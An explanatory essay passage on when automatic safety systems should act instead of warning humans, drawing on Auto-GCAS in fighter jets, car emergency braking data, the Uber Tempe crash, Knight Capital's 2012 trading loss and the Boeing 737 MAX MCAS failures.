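The test pilots had helped to develop the system and might have viewed it more favourably than other pilots would. The Air Force therefore planned a four-year study of ordinary F-16 crews, according to Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*. Ho, Sadler and colleagues published the study's first-year results in 2017. Crews generally trusted the system, partly because it had saved lives, and tended to blame its faults on hardware. However, the chevrons again seemed able to change how pilots flew.

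### Counting the aircraft saved

In December 2026, Lockheed Martin credited Auto-GCAS with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The US Air Force had already counted 12 F-16s and three F-22s saved by 2022, The Aviationist reports. Either the system has saved no more F-16s since 2022 or the company has not updated its figure.

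A count of saves leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent, and it may include pilots who would have recovered in time by themselves. The Arizona student, for example, woke and pulled up while the automatic recovery was under way. Even so, saving a dozen aircraft and their pilots would justify a few unnecessary recoveries.

The US Navy's F/A-18 Super Hornets have had a terrain warning that gives recovery instructions, which the pilot must carry out. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the Navy would begin adding automatic recovery.

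### Cars that warn and then brake

Forward collision warning alerts a driver that the car is about to hit something ahead, and automatic emergency braking applies the brakes if the driver does too little. UN Regulation 152, which covers automatic braking in cars, normally requires the warning about a vehicle ahead to come at least 0.8 seconds before the car brakes hard. Only about 14% of drivers in Hansman's distribution would respond that quickly, so a warning at the legal minimum is a poor substitute for automatic braking. Drivers can still interrupt the braking with a deliberate action, such as pressing the accelerator hard.

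In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers, compared the crash records of cars with and without these systems. The table shows how much less often the equipped cars rear-ended another vehicle.

| System | All such crashes | Crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Automatic braking at low speeds only | 43% fewer | 45% fewer |
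| Warning and automatic braking | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |

Warnings help some drivers, but adding automatic braking nearly doubled the reduction in crashes and nearly tripled the reduction in crashes with injuries. The systems with and without braking were on different makes and models, so differences between the cars or their owners may explain part of the gap.

Automatic braking has since improved. It cut these crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023, according to a 2025 report from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, which brings together carmakers and the US road safety regulator.

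Automatic braking works less well for pedestrians. Cicchino found in 2022 that systems designed to brake for pedestrians reduced crashes with them by 27% overall, but made no measurable difference on dark roads without street lighting.

### When the car leaves it to the driver

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB's 2019 report shows what can happen when designers suppress automatic braking and rely on a person who has no time to act.

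The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not predict her path correctly. It recognized that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to hold off braking for one second in such cases, to avoid braking hard for false detections. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for the operator, who had been looking at a phone, to prevent the crash.

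Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the event and slowed the car to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. Uber had reduced the risk of unnecessary braking by relying on a response that no human could make.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails and 45 minutes

Knight Capital was one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States. On 1 August 2012, its software began sending unintended trading orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million. In 2013, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, issued an order explaining what had gone wrong.

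Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician missed the last one. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, and the new type of order switched it back on. Power Peg no longer detected when it had bought or sold enough shares, so it kept sending orders.

At about 8:01 that morning, an internal system began emailing a group of staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It had sent them 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

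The staff had nearly 90 minutes, so a proper alert could have prevented the whole loss. It would have needed to:

- reach a particular person who was on duty and had to acknowledge it;
- combine the 97 emails into one message;
- state the consequence and the action, such as "Server 8 has old code. Do not start trading."

The actual wording was low-level detail. Someone unfamiliar with the software could even have taken "disabled" to mean the old function was safely off.

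Once the market opened, the supervisors had far less time. In about 45 minutes, the software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades and built up positions worth about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million per second. If someone had taken two minutes to read an alert, understand it and stop the system, the positions would have grown by roughly $300 million at that rate.

Staff also made the problem worse while trying to fix it. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and the old function then started there too. A monitoring screen showed them Knight's positions but did not generate alerts, and they could not tell the cause from the positions.

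An automatic stop could have blocked further orders before anyone had found the cause. It could have compared the number of shares traded with the number customers had ordered, and acted as soon as too many had been traded. Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At the average rate the positions grew, they would have passed that limit in about a second.

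A false stop would also have harmed customers, since their orders would have gone unfilled while staff investigated. But staff could have restarted trading within minutes, whereas they could not simply cancel 4 million completed trades. An automatic action is easier to justify when it is easier to reverse than the event it prevents.

### Errors that only an automatic system can make

Automatic action can also cause accidents. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS was meant to push the nose down when the aircraft was close to stalling. It relied on a single sensor for the angle of the airflow. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, that sensor gave false readings and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. All 346 people on the two aircraft died.

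The Lion Air pilots countered the MCAS software more than 20 times. They could have stopped it with two switches, but Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual, and the pilots had to work out the problem while several other alerts were active. A false stall warning would also have confused them, but it would not have moved the aircraft.

Auto-GCAS makes one short recovery that pilots recognize, then returns control. Pilots know about the system and can switch it off. MCAS, by contrast, could act repeatedly on the same false reading without the pilots knowing it existed. Although MCAS was meant to help pilots, its designers relied on them to recognize a fault and respond within seconds.

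The errors automatic brakes make are less dramatic. In 2022, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. Six of the complaints alleged collisions with minor injuries. Such errors are a reason to require stronger evidence before braking than before warning, as in the earlier calculation, and to let the driver interrupt the braking.

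The objection that automatic action removes human control is most convincing when a person would have had time to decide. Automatic action takes little control from a pilot with 1.5 seconds left, and none from a pilot who is unconscious. People can still exercise control beforehand by deciding what the system may do, when it may do it and how to stop it. The test pilots who flew at the ground to find their own limits had that kind of control over Auto-GCAS, but the pilots of the 737 MAX did not have it over MCAS.
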